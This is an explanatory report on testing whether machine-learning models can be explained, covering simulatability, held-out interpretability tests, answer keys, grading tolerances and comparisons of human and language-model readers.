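# Testing whether a model can be explained: interpretability suites with held-out tests

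## What it means to test whether a model can be explained

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which someone can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Researchers have never agreed on how to measure it. One approach is to give a reader a description of the model, ask them to predict what the model does in cases they have not seen, and compare their predictions with the model's actual behaviour.

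Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, built a suite of such tests, and one of the simplest goes as follows. They generate data from a known rule, y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, and add a third column, x₂, that has no bearing on y. Then they fit a model to the data and print it:

y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

The reader gets this line and is asked what the model predicts for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0. Substituting these values gives 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. The rule behind the data would give 6, but the reader has to predict the model's output, including its mistakes.

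The subject model is the model being examined. The reader is the person or language model that answers the test questions, and the description is what the reader sees of the subject model, in this case one line of algebra. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written questions. Singh and colleagues used one as the reader so that they could compute a score without running human trials.

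The printed equation is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. A decision tree is a flow chart. The reader starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no question about one input at each node (is the patient over 50?), and follows the branches down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. An additive model adds up the inputs' effects as a linear model does, but uses a curve for each input instead of a coefficient, so that risk can rise with age up to 60 and then level off. Its basic form leaves out interactions between inputs, which keeps it nearly as readable as a linear model, according to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018). Small models of all three kinds fit on a page, unlike a large neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums.

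### Simulatability

The equation test measures simulatability, the degree to which a reader can predict what the subject model will do. Lipton (2016) did much to popularize the term in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where he complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three ways a model can be transparent. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model has a plain meaning, like the tree node "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

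Lipton also pointed out that no family of models is automatically simulatable. A deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still label whole families, though. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts decision trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability.

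Lipton treated simulatability as something to judge by looking at the model, but the idea of testing it by experiment is older. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at prediction with more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than by studying the data alone. Thirty years later Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned this last grade into a definition that others could apply. According to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), they defined a program's comprehensibility for a given population as the average accuracy with which members of that population, after studying the program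 briefly and without looking at it again, use it to classify new material drawn at random. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) reports an earlier experiment, from 2011, in which Johan Huysmans and colleagues had 51 non-experts classify cases by hand from decision tables, trees and rules. Participants did best with the tables.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described three grades of evaluation. The most demanding tests whether experts, such as doctors diagnosing patients, do their real work better with the system. In the middle grade, ordinary people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The least demanding uses no people, only a formal proxy such as the number of nodes in a tree, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy. The equation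 test with a language model as reader doesn't fit neatly into any one grade. The task comes from the middle grade, but because no people take part, the score is still a proxy for what people would understand.

Two of the tasks they proposed for the middle grade have become standard. In forward simulation, the reader sees a description and an input and predicts the output, as with the equation above. The other task, counterfactual simulation, has had two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim showed the reader an input and its output and asked what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited the input themselves and had people predict the new output, which is easier to do at scale than collecting people's own edits. Because these tasks differ, this report uses "counterfactual simulation" for predicting the effect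 of a known change and "inverse question" for finding an input that produces a stated output.

The printed equation makes some questions easier to answer than others. The model predicts 5.97 when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are zero. If x₁ then goes from 0 to 1, the prediction rises by 1.97 to 7.94, and the reader needs only one coefficient to work out the change. The inverse question takes more steps. To find which x₀ gives 8.95 with the other inputs at zero, the reader has to subtract 0.01 and divide by 2.98 to get 3. A decision tree makes inverse questions easier because its leaves show every output it can give.

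### Why counting parts cannot compare families

Counting a model's parts takes less work than asking people about it. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) reports a "model size" for every model it compares: the number of coefficients for linear models, leaves for trees, and rules for rule-based models. This is sensible within one family, since a shorter equation has fewer terms to multiply. But the counts aren't comparable between families, so they don't show whether a tree with eight leaves is simpler than an equation with eight coefficients. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen methods on 216 datasets and concluded that nobody can compare interpretability across such different models in a consistent and objective way, so they mainly compared predictive performance instead.

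*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a way to compare the complexity of different kinds of model. Its measure, "decision complexity", is the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction. For a tree that is the number of nodes, for a linear model the number of inputs, and for a neural network the number of connections. A balanced tree with 31 nodes and a linear model with 30 inputs score almost the same, but a reader can get an answer from the tree with four comparisons, while the linear model takes thirty multiplications and a sum. This happens because the total size of a tree can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf, as Lipton had already noticed. Counting only the path would not fix the measure, because a reader has to search the whole tree to answer a question such as "which patients does the model rate as high risk?"

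Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found the same problem with actual readers in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They gave 46 graduate students two stand-ins for one large diabetes-risk model: a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list, which is a chain of if-then-else statements. The students did as well or better with the tree. The order of the rule list confused them, since each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. One question required seeing which lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication; 65% answered it correctly using the list, and 91% answered the matching question correctly using the tree.

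A test of behaviour can compare different kinds of model directly, because people can be asked to predict the output of an equation, a tree or a network, and each prediction is either right or wrong. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) accordingly defines one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new random samples. Slack, Friedler and colleagues made roughly that comparison in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose sum becomes a yes or a no) and a very small neural network, first on one input and then on a slightly changed version of it. If all 930 people whose answers counted had guessed, about 465 would have been right.

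| Subject model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

The trees clearly do best. On the changed input, the network's score is not significantly better than chance. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs, hoping to find a proxy that works across model families. More operations went with lower accuracy for trees, but they found no clear trend for the other two families.

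A high score on these tasks doesn't prove that someone understands the model. Participants worked out the logistic regression and the network on a worksheet, one multiplication at a time, and a person can fill in a worksheet correctly without any idea of what the model is doing. Slack and colleagues therefore treat the tasks as a lower bound, meaning that a model people cannot simulate should not count as interpretable, but one they can simulate is not necessarily interpretable. The task with the changed input is probably the better test of understanding. People had no blanks to fill in the second time and finished much faster, which suggests that they reasoned from the change instead of redoing the calculation.

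### A model, an explanation or a tool

When the description is the model itself, as with the printed equation, the reader answers questions about the model by reading it directly. If the reader fails, it is because the model is too big, the layout is bad, or the reader is not capable enough.

Most models are too big to print, so someone has to explain them after the fact, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The explanation may be a smaller model that imitates the large one, like the tree and the rule list in the diabetes study, or it may be the subject model's own words. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who takes this explanation at face value will expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins too, and the experimenter can check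 by asking the model.

A post-hoc explanation can leave a reader wrong about the model in two ways. The reader can misunderstand the explanation, or understand it perfectly and be misled because it misdescribes the model. Bastani and colleagues checked the second possibility separately, using four diabetes questions that they could also answer from the original model. The tree gave the correct answer to all four and the rule list to three, so a student who had mastered the rule list would still have been wrong about the model on one of the four.

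A test can also evaluate a tool that reads the subject model's internals, the numbers inside a network while it processes an input, and turns them into something legible. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined several such tools on a network that guesses people's professions from short biographies. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's internal activity into separate pieces and labels each with words; for the class "dentist" it displayed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Access to the internals does not guarantee a good description. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a network's raw weights is perfectly faithful to the network, but hardly anyone could predict anything from it. The tool's score therefore has to depend on what readers can do with its output. Even then, success on a single network may be due more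 to the network than to the tool.

In all these cases, the score applies to a subject model, a description and a reader together. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) likewise defines interpretability for a user with limited computational ability. Changing any one of the three can change the result. Slack and colleagues found no significant difference between logistic regression and neural networks on the original input, and suspected that the near-identical worksheets were the reason. If so, the result came from the description. Poché and colleagues kept the subject models and explanations fixed and changed the reader. The explanations brought small gains with three of four language models as readers, but the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.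 "Decision trees are interpretable" is therefore a claim about particular trees, presented in a particular form to particular readers.

The reader might also have done well without the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accounts for this by measuring uplift, which is the accuracy of an automated reader that gets the explanations minus the accuracy of one that does not. This is close to Michie's requirement that people do better than they would with the data alone.

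### Why the cases have to be new

Machine learning practitioners normally keep some data, called held-out data, out of training and use it only to check the result. *Cross-validation*, a guide in the documentation for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, explains that a model which just repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score on them but predict nothing useful about new data.

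A description can earn a high score in the same way, by listing answers. Suppose the reader gets a list instead of the equation: the model outputs 5.97 at (2, 0, 0), 1.98 at (0, 1, 0) and 4.96 at (1, 1, 0). The reader can score full marks on those three inputs by looking them up, but the list has no entry for a fourth. Because this model is so simple, a sharp reader might guess that it is linear and work out the coefficients of x₀ and x₁, but not of x₂, which is zero in all three cases. If the model were a tree or a set of curves, its outputs between the listed points could be almost anything. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score on the listed inputs whether the reader understands the model.

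The test cases must be new to the reader. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same data points for explaining and for testing. Some explanations also include the model's predicted probability for the case they explain, so a reader tested on that case has nothing to work out. Hase and Bansal therefore tested forward simulation only on inputs that no explanation had covered.

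The questions must also be new to whoever writes the description. Someone who knows that the questions will include (2, 0, 0) can write 5.97 into the description, and choosing the reader carefully won't reveal this. Suites therefore separate development tests, whose results may guide changes to the model or its description, from held-out tests, which are used only to check the resulting model and description. Singh and colleagues, whose descriptions came from an automated search that had access to its own scores, held out 157 of their 200 tests.

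## Building one test: from a fitted model to a graded answer

In all 200 tests in Singh and colleagues' suite, as in the equation test, the testers generate data from a function they chose, fit a model to the data, print the fitted model and ask a language model a question about it. Most of the answers are numbers. If the language model's reply falls within a set distance of the answer key, the fitted model passes the test. The fitted model's score is the share of tests it passes.

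### From data to score

The equation y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01 came from ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. The fitted coefficients differ slightly from the 3, 2 and 0 of the original function because the penalty shrinks them towards zero and noise in the data shifts them.

Singh and colleagues wrote their models in Python, where every object has a `__str__` method that returns the text printed for it. Whoever writes the model decides what that text contains. It can be a linear model's equation, a tree's branches, or a table of values for each curve in an additive model. The reader, GPT-4o in most of the experiments, saw only this text. It did not see the data or the function behind the data, and it could not run the model.

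The point prediction at x₀ = 2, with the other inputs at zero, is 5.97. An inverse question on the same printout might be: which x₀ makes the model predict 8.50 if the other inputs stay at zero? The reader works backwards:

x₀ = (8.50 − 0.01) / 2.98 ≈ 2.85

Both questions require the same two numbers from the printout, 2.98 and 0.01, but they don't expose the same mistakes. A reader who forgets the intercept, 0.01, gets 5.96 on the point prediction, which is slightly off, but still gets the correct answer to two decimals, 2.85, on the inverse question.

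Other tests use different functions, some with twenty columns of which only four matter, and the testers fit a new model of the same kind to each dataset. The score therefore measures a method of fitting and printing models, not any single fitted model. A method with a good score can still produce an unreadable printout on a particular dataset, especially one messier than the small artificial datasets in the tests.

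Every test counts equally, so the mix of questions affects what the score means. Of the 43 development tests, 17 are point simulations and only two are inverse questions, so a model could fail both inverse questions and still score 95%. Singh and colleagues spread the 157 held-out tests almost evenly across six families of question.

### Six families of question

The table gives one development test and one held-out test from each family. The pass rates pool all the models from nine runs of an automated search for better models, including the standard baseline models. Because the search optimized for passing the development tests, the pass rates on those tests are probably higher than they would be for models not produced by such a search.

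| Family | Development test | Passed | Held-out test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Name the most important input | 97% | Name the single input with no effect | 7% |
| Point simulation | Predict the output for one input | 90% | Predict the output of a model with a non-zero intercept | 26% |
| Sensitivity analysis | Give the exact effect of a one-unit change | 79% | Give the effect of a change of several units | 19% |
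| Counterfactual reasoning | Find the input that produces a target output | 25% | Find it when many inputs have no effect | 26% |
| Structural understanding | Decide whether ten operations are enough to compute the model | 81% | Find the input value that gives the highest output | 33% |
| Complex functions | Predict from a line with three segments | 83% | Predict from an exponential decay | 25% |

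Singh and colleagues call inverse questions "counterfactual reasoning". The suite's similarly named "counterfactual prediction" test belongs to point simulation and only requires the reader to predict the output for a different input. Models passed this test 89% of the time.

**Feature attribution.** A reader can often answer these questions by finding the largest number. In the ridge equation that is 2.98, the coefficient of x₀, so x₀ matters most if all the columns vary by similar amounts. If x₀ hardly changed from row to row, x₁ could affect the predictions more despite its smaller coefficient. Some tests concern a particular case, so the reader also has to multiply each coefficient by its input. At x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 2, x₀ contributes 1.49 and x₁ contributes 3.94, so x₁ matters more. Models passed the development version of this test every time.

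Attribution reveals very little about structure. The answer "x₀" is correct for 2.98·x₀, for −2.98·x₀ and for many nonlinear functions of x₀, so a reader can name the most important input without knowing whether raising it raises the output. The development suite has a separate test for the sign and size of an effect, and models passed it 76% of the time.

The 7% pass rate for naming the inert input is strange, because picking one of the ten inputs at random would give 10%. The question can't be hard in itself, since a very similar development test, naming the inputs with negligible effect, has a pass rate of 87%. Perhaps many printouts omit unused inputs, so the reader has to notice which name is missing. Or the inert column may have a small coefficient in the fitted models while some other column has an even smaller one. Either way, a rate below chance is a reason to inspect the question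 before drawing conclusions about the models.

**Point simulation** is forward simulation, and it comes closest to what Lipton meant by simulatability. Each test checks the model at one point. At (2, 0, 0) the reader never uses the coefficients of x₁ and x₂, so a printout with both wrong would still pass. Tests in which every input is active use all the coefficients, but they require longer sums. With twelve active inputs the pass rate drops to 24%, and some of those failures may be arithmetic slips by a reader who understood the equation.

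The number of inputs alone doesn't explain the pass rates. On the held-out tests, models with two to four inputs passed 29% of the time and models with seven to nine active inputs passed 90%. The lowest rate in the development suite, 13%, is for comparing the model's output on two complex samples. If the reader only had to name the sample with the higher output, random guessing would pass half the time. The test's label includes the word "anti-intuitive", which suggests that the testers picked samples where the obvious guess is wrong. This is a sensible way to catch readers who guess from the largest input value, but it means that the 13% partly reflects the choice of samples.

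People who can simulate a model do not necessarily judge it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. Those who saw the inner workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

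In **sensitivity analysis**, the reader predicts how much the output changes when an input changes. In a linear model, the coefficient gives the answer wherever the change starts. In a tree, the answer depends on the starting point. A patient's age can rise from 51 to 52 without crossing any threshold, leaving the prediction unchanged, while a rise from 50 to 51 may send the patient down another branch. One sensitivity question therefore covers the model's behaviour at only one starting point. To find out whether the reader knows that an effect is constant, the testers would have to repeat the question from several starting points.

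Wording seems to matter a lot in this family. Models passed 88% of the held-out tests on the effect of a one-unit change, but only 33% when the question described the change as a decrease. For a linear model, the two answers are the same coefficient with opposite signs. A reader may, for example, write "1.97" for a fall of 1.97 when the answer key has −1.97, and the failure would then come from misunderstanding the answer format.

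**Counterfactual reasoning.** Most printouts are not arranged for working backwards from an output. The development test with a target output has a pass rate of 25%, compared with 90% for a point prediction. Studies of people show a similar difference in effort, although not all of their counterfactual tasks involve working backwards. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants consistently answered simulation questions fastest and counterfactual questions slowest. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommender systems, participants without an explanation took an average of 52 seconds to answer a simulation question and 113 seconds to answer a counterfactual question, which required several simulations in a row.

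Inverse questions can have more than one right answer, or none. If the output is x₀², both 2 and −2 produce 4. A tree gives the same output over a whole range of inputs and can only produce the values in its leaves. The question about 8.50 has to set the other inputs to zero because otherwise infinitely many combinations would work. These questions can be graded more forgivingly by feeding the reader's answer back into the model and checking whether the output matches the target, instead of comparing the answer with one stored value.

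**Structural understanding** questions concern the model as a whole, such as where its output crosses some level, what range of outputs it can produce, or which input value gives the highest output. A reader who can answer them has had to look beyond a single case. Still, each answer covers only one property, and some properties are superficial. For example, a reader can decide whether ten operations are enough to compute a model by counting its terms, without knowing what the terms do. For a linear model, asking for the highest output only makes sense if the inputs have limits, since otherwise the output keeps rising.

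**Complex functions.** For the last family, the testers generate data from functions with curves, thresholds or interactions, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ + 1.5·x₀·x₁. When x₀ is 0, raising x₁ by one adds 2 to y, but when x₀ is 1, it adds 3.5. A reader who adds up separate effects will get this wrong, so the test can show whether the reader understood the interaction. The pass rate is 50%. But some models, including linear and basic additive models, cannot represent the interaction. Whether such a model should fail depends on where the answer key comes from.

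### Two sources for the answer key

Singh and colleagues take the answer key from the fitted model in some tests and from the function that generated the data in others. The two answers are very close for the ridge equation (5.97 and 6), but they differ widely when the model fits badly.

One development test is based on y = 3x₀² − 2x₁² + x₂. A linear model can't represent the squared terms. If the inputs are independent and spread symmetrically around zero with a variance of one, the best linear fit is y = x₂ + 1. At (2, 0, 0) this model predicts 1, while the function gives 12. A reader who understands the printout perfectly will answer 1, which is correct if the answer key comes from the model but off by 11 if it comes from the function.

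When answers are graded against the function, a poor fit looks like poor transparency. A failure could mean that the printout was confusing, or that the model was inaccurate and the printout described it correctly. A description could also misreport the model and still pass, as long as it stated the function correctly.

Other researchers have run into the same problem when evaluating feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish explanations that correctly identify the inputs that determine the true label in the data from those that correctly identify the inputs that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern. They use the model's behaviour as their standard and criticise several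 earlier test sets for tabular data, whose answer keys did not depend on the model.

Even a model that fits its data well may not use all the relevant features. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a network on artificial data with planted features. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the features in the corner and ignoring those in the centre. Anyone who took the answer key from the data would have marked a correct explanation of this network as wrong. *AttributionLab* therefore uses hand-built networks as well as artificial data.

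If the data is simple enough, the answer key taken from the model can match the one taken from the data. Slack and colleagues made four artificial datasets on which their trees, logistic regressions and neural networks all classified every test point correctly. A match is harder to arrange when the output is a number, as in Singh and colleagues' suite, because noise nearly always shifts the fitted coefficients slightly.

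One reason to use the function as the key is that Singh and colleagues built their models for data analysis, where an analyst usually wants to learn about the data and uses the model only as a means. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied this choice for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model uses only x₀, and x₁ is nearly a copy of x₀. An explanation true to the model gives x₁ no credit, while one true to the data gives it some because x₁ carries information about the outcome. Chen and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the application, and gave credit scoring and biological discovery as examples. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model used, while a biologist wants to learn about the organism.

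A test of whether a model can be explained has to take its answer key from the model rather than the function it was fitted to. Testers who want to keep the function as well could compute both answers for every test. Where the two answers differ by more than the tolerance, a failure measured against the function is evidence about the fit, and the testers could count it separately.

Using the model as the key is easy for predictions, since the testers only have to run it. For attribution they also need a definition of importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues change part of the input and record how much the output moves:

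importance of a part = f(input) − f(input with that part altered)

where f is the model. In the ridge model, the prediction at (2, 1, 0) is 7.94. Setting x₀ to zero lowers it to 1.98, so x₀ has an importance of 5.96. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 5.97, which gives x₁ an importance of 1.97. But zero is an arbitrary choice. If the testers replaced x₁ with its average instead, and the average happened to be 1, nothing would change and x₁ would have no importance in this case. With real data, altering an input can also produce a case unlike anything the model has seen, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use artificial data to avoid this.

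### How close is close enough

A reader doing arithmetic will make small errors, so the testers need a tolerance. The table applies three tolerances to possible replies for the point prediction, where the correct answer is 5.97.

| Reply | How the reader might get it | Error | Within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.97 | Correct substitution | 0% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
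| 5.96 | Forgetting the intercept | 0.17% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 6.00 | Guessing the function behind the data | 0.50% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3.95 | Using the coefficient of x₁ for x₀ | 34% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three tolerances catch the serious mistake in the last row. Only the strictest separates a reader who used the printed coefficients from one who guessed that the function was 3x₀. But it also fails a reader who understood the equation and forgot the 0.01, so no percentage both rejects the guess and allows that omission.

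The choice of scoring rule can also change how systems compare. *WirelessBench* (2026), a set of wireless-network problems for language models, reports scores both with a tolerance and with near-exact matching, which requires answers to be within 0.1%. GPT-4o's score fell from 68% to 52% under the stricter rule because many of its answers were close but not exact. A system that used software tools for its calculations fell only from 85% to 79%. Exact matching penalizes a rounding error as much as a wrong unit, though only the wrong unit would be dangerous in a real network.

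Other tasks require an exact answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had 205 language models count identical items and accepted only the exact total. One model counted reliably up to 317 items. A 5% tolerance would let it be off by 15 at that length, so the test would measure whether it knew the approximate size of the list.

Relative error is misleading when the prediction is near zero. At (0, 0, 0) the ridge model predicts 0.01, so a reader who answers 0 is off by only 0.01 but has a relative error of 100%. A fixed margin avoids this problem but makes questions about small changes too easy. With a margin of 0.5, a reader could answer 0 to every question about a small change and pass. For example, if x₀ rises by 0.1, the output rises by about 0.30, so 0 is within the margin. If x₀ rises by 5, the output rises by 14.9, and the reader has to be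 accurate to within about 3%. A fixed margin would therefore favour small steps, and the held-out pass rates do differ in that direction, at 95% for steps of less than one unit and 19% for steps of several units. Other differences between the tests could also be responsible.

Testers can combine the two rules by accepting an answer a for a key k when

|a − k| ≤ max(m, r·|k|)

with m as the fixed margin and r as the percentage. They still have to choose m and r, and a value that suits one question may be useless for another. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, deals with this question by question. An earlier version gave the automatic grader one general instruction, that a number had to be correct to the last significant figure. The new version writes the range of acceptable answers into each key. An interpretability suite could do the same and set each range narrow enough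 to exclude the mistake that the question is supposed to catch.

### Lucky passes

A wide tolerance also makes a random guess more likely to pass. Suppose a reader has no description and guesses at random between −10 and 10. If the key is 5.97, the reader has about a 3% chance of passing with a tolerance of 5%, and about a 12% chance with a tolerance of 20%. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess has a 50% chance of passing.

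Testers can correct a pass rate for guessing. If p is the observed pass rate and c is the rate from guessing, the corrected rate is (p − c) / (1 − c). Before the correction, two tests with pass rates of 81% and 79% look about equally hard. The first, a development test on whether ten operations are enough, has a yes-or-no answer, so c is 50% and the corrected rate is 62%. The second, on the exact effect of a one-unit change, stays close to 79% because few guesses would land inside its tight tolerance.

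The formula assumes random guessing, but readers don't usually guess randomly. If most of the correct answers are "yes", a reader who always says yes will be right more than half the time. Slack and colleagues guarded against this by choosing inputs so that "yes" was correct half the time, both before and after the change to the input. The correct answer also changed in half of the pairs. Participants who always said yes, or always repeated their previous answer, would therefore have been right only 50% of the time.

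Multiple-choice questions also let a model answer correctly without working out the answer. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave language models 670 problems from atmospheric science in two formats. In one, the model chose from four options, and in the other it saw no options and had to write a program that computed the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60% without them, at a tolerance of 5%. Widening the tolerance to 20% raised the 60% only to 62%, so near misses don't explain the gap, and correcting for guesses left the score with options at 93%. The replies show that models often computed a value that was far off and then picked the nearest option, sometimes after remarking that their value was not on the list.

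Ran and colleagues also found that 19 of the 67 templates behind these problems had defective answer keys. Removing those templates raised scores for computed answers by 6 to 18 points, but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. Multiple-choice options can hide a defective key because a model may select the key's answer even when it is wrong. Scores on the two formats still differed by 12 to 27 points after the removal.

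Open numerical questions are therefore the better default for an interpretability suite, and most of Singh and colleagues' questions already have numerical answers. With human readers, however, harder formats can give noisier results. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) compared five-choice forward simulation with a two-choice test. Results from the five-choice test varied so much that no model came out clearly ahead, possibly because participants had more room for error. The researchers preferred the two-choice test, even though it is easier to pass by luck. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, participants scored highest at spotting errors, but that task had only two options (correct or incorrect) while the others had at least four, so the format may explain part of the lead.

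Lucky passes occur in Singh and colleagues' suite. When GPT-5.4 was the reader in a second grading of the same models, it often declined to answer because the printout did not contain the information. GPT-4o had sometimes answered those questions anyway, and was occasionally right.

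## Who answers the questions: people, language models and limits on the reader

Some readers can understand a printout that others can't, so interpreting a score requires knowing who or what answered the questions. The first readers in these tests were people. Language models now do much of the answering because they can handle thousands of questions cheaply, but their results don't always match people's, or each other's.

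### People as readers

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students had to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then repeated the task with the same examples and inputs, but with explanations attached to the 16 examples. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The uplift is the change in accuracy between the two rounds. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the network was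 right on exactly half of them, so guessing the true label would not have helped.

They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to the five features that matter most near the input. Anchor states a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The decision-boundary method lists small edits that lead to a different prediction. The prototype method shows the most similar case from a stored set, and the composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two split the same 2,166 answers in different ways.

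| Explanation | Tabular data | Text | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are clearly different from zero: LIME on tabular data and the prototype method on the counterfactual test. The margins of error are wide, about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could have missed smaller benefits. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will also produce about one significant result by chance. Practice may account for some of the gains, since every student answered the same questions twice and no control group repeated them without explanations. The prototype result is also harder to compare with the others, because that method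 is itself a neural network and the students who used it were predicting a different model.

Explanations did not help students with one question, about a review that called a film "bittersweet". The network rated the original review as positive and an edited version, which had "teary" instead of "bittersweet" and other changes, as negative. Anchor's rule for the positive rating required the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited version. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students answered correctly 7 times out of 13.

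The students' forward scores partly measure memory, because the students could not look back at the 16 examples while making forward predictions. Some reported struggling to remember what they had learned.

Even with a perfect explanation, many people can do no better than chance at predicting a model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of a fluctuating line and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The simulated AI followed a known rule, assigning lines with an added peak to class A and lines with an added dip to class B. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that decided the class. When the heatmap was in exactly the right place, people got 69% right on average. Some scored very high, while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When the highlighted region overlapped the right one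 by only 55%, the average fell to 52.5%.

Afterwards, only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps could state the rule, and some participants who made accurate predictions described the wrong rule. Everyone in that group had the same subject model and descriptions, so the spread in their scores must come largely from differences between readers.

### People and language models on the same task

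Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave human and language-model readers the same task. The researchers first asked three language models yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and collected each model's explanation of its answer. Each reader then predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, with or without seeing the explanation.

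The 28 human volunteers, who predicted only GPT-4, improved from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Among language models in the same role, GPT-3.5-turbo improved by about 30 points and the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15.

These gains are not comparable with the human one because people had to answer every question, while the language models could say they couldn't tell, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. The table breaks down GPT-3.5-turbo's results for one set of questions, in which GPT-4 explained its answers step by step and Llama-3.3 wrote the follow-ups. The last row shows how we calculate GPT-3.5-turbo would have done if it had tossed a coin whenever it said it couldn't tell.

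| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 55% | 88% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 84% | 87% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 46% | 76% |
| Correct with coin tosses added | 69% | 82% |

Most of the 30-point gain came from answering more often. If guesses had been forced, the gain would have been less than half as large, but still larger than the human gain. On follow-up questions written by Llama-3.3, people scored 58% with or without explanations.

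The two kinds of reader also disagreed about individual questions. When a person and the language model both made a prediction, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The volunteers' written reasons suggest that a persuasive explanation can make people's predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that the model being explained would call police officers dangerous.

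### Replacing one language model with another

Singh and colleagues took 41 of their models, some standard and some from the automated search, and repeated the tests with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-4o. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Haiku. Scores were lower with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o, and higher with Haiku. Haiku received a reworded prompt, which may partly explain its higher scores.

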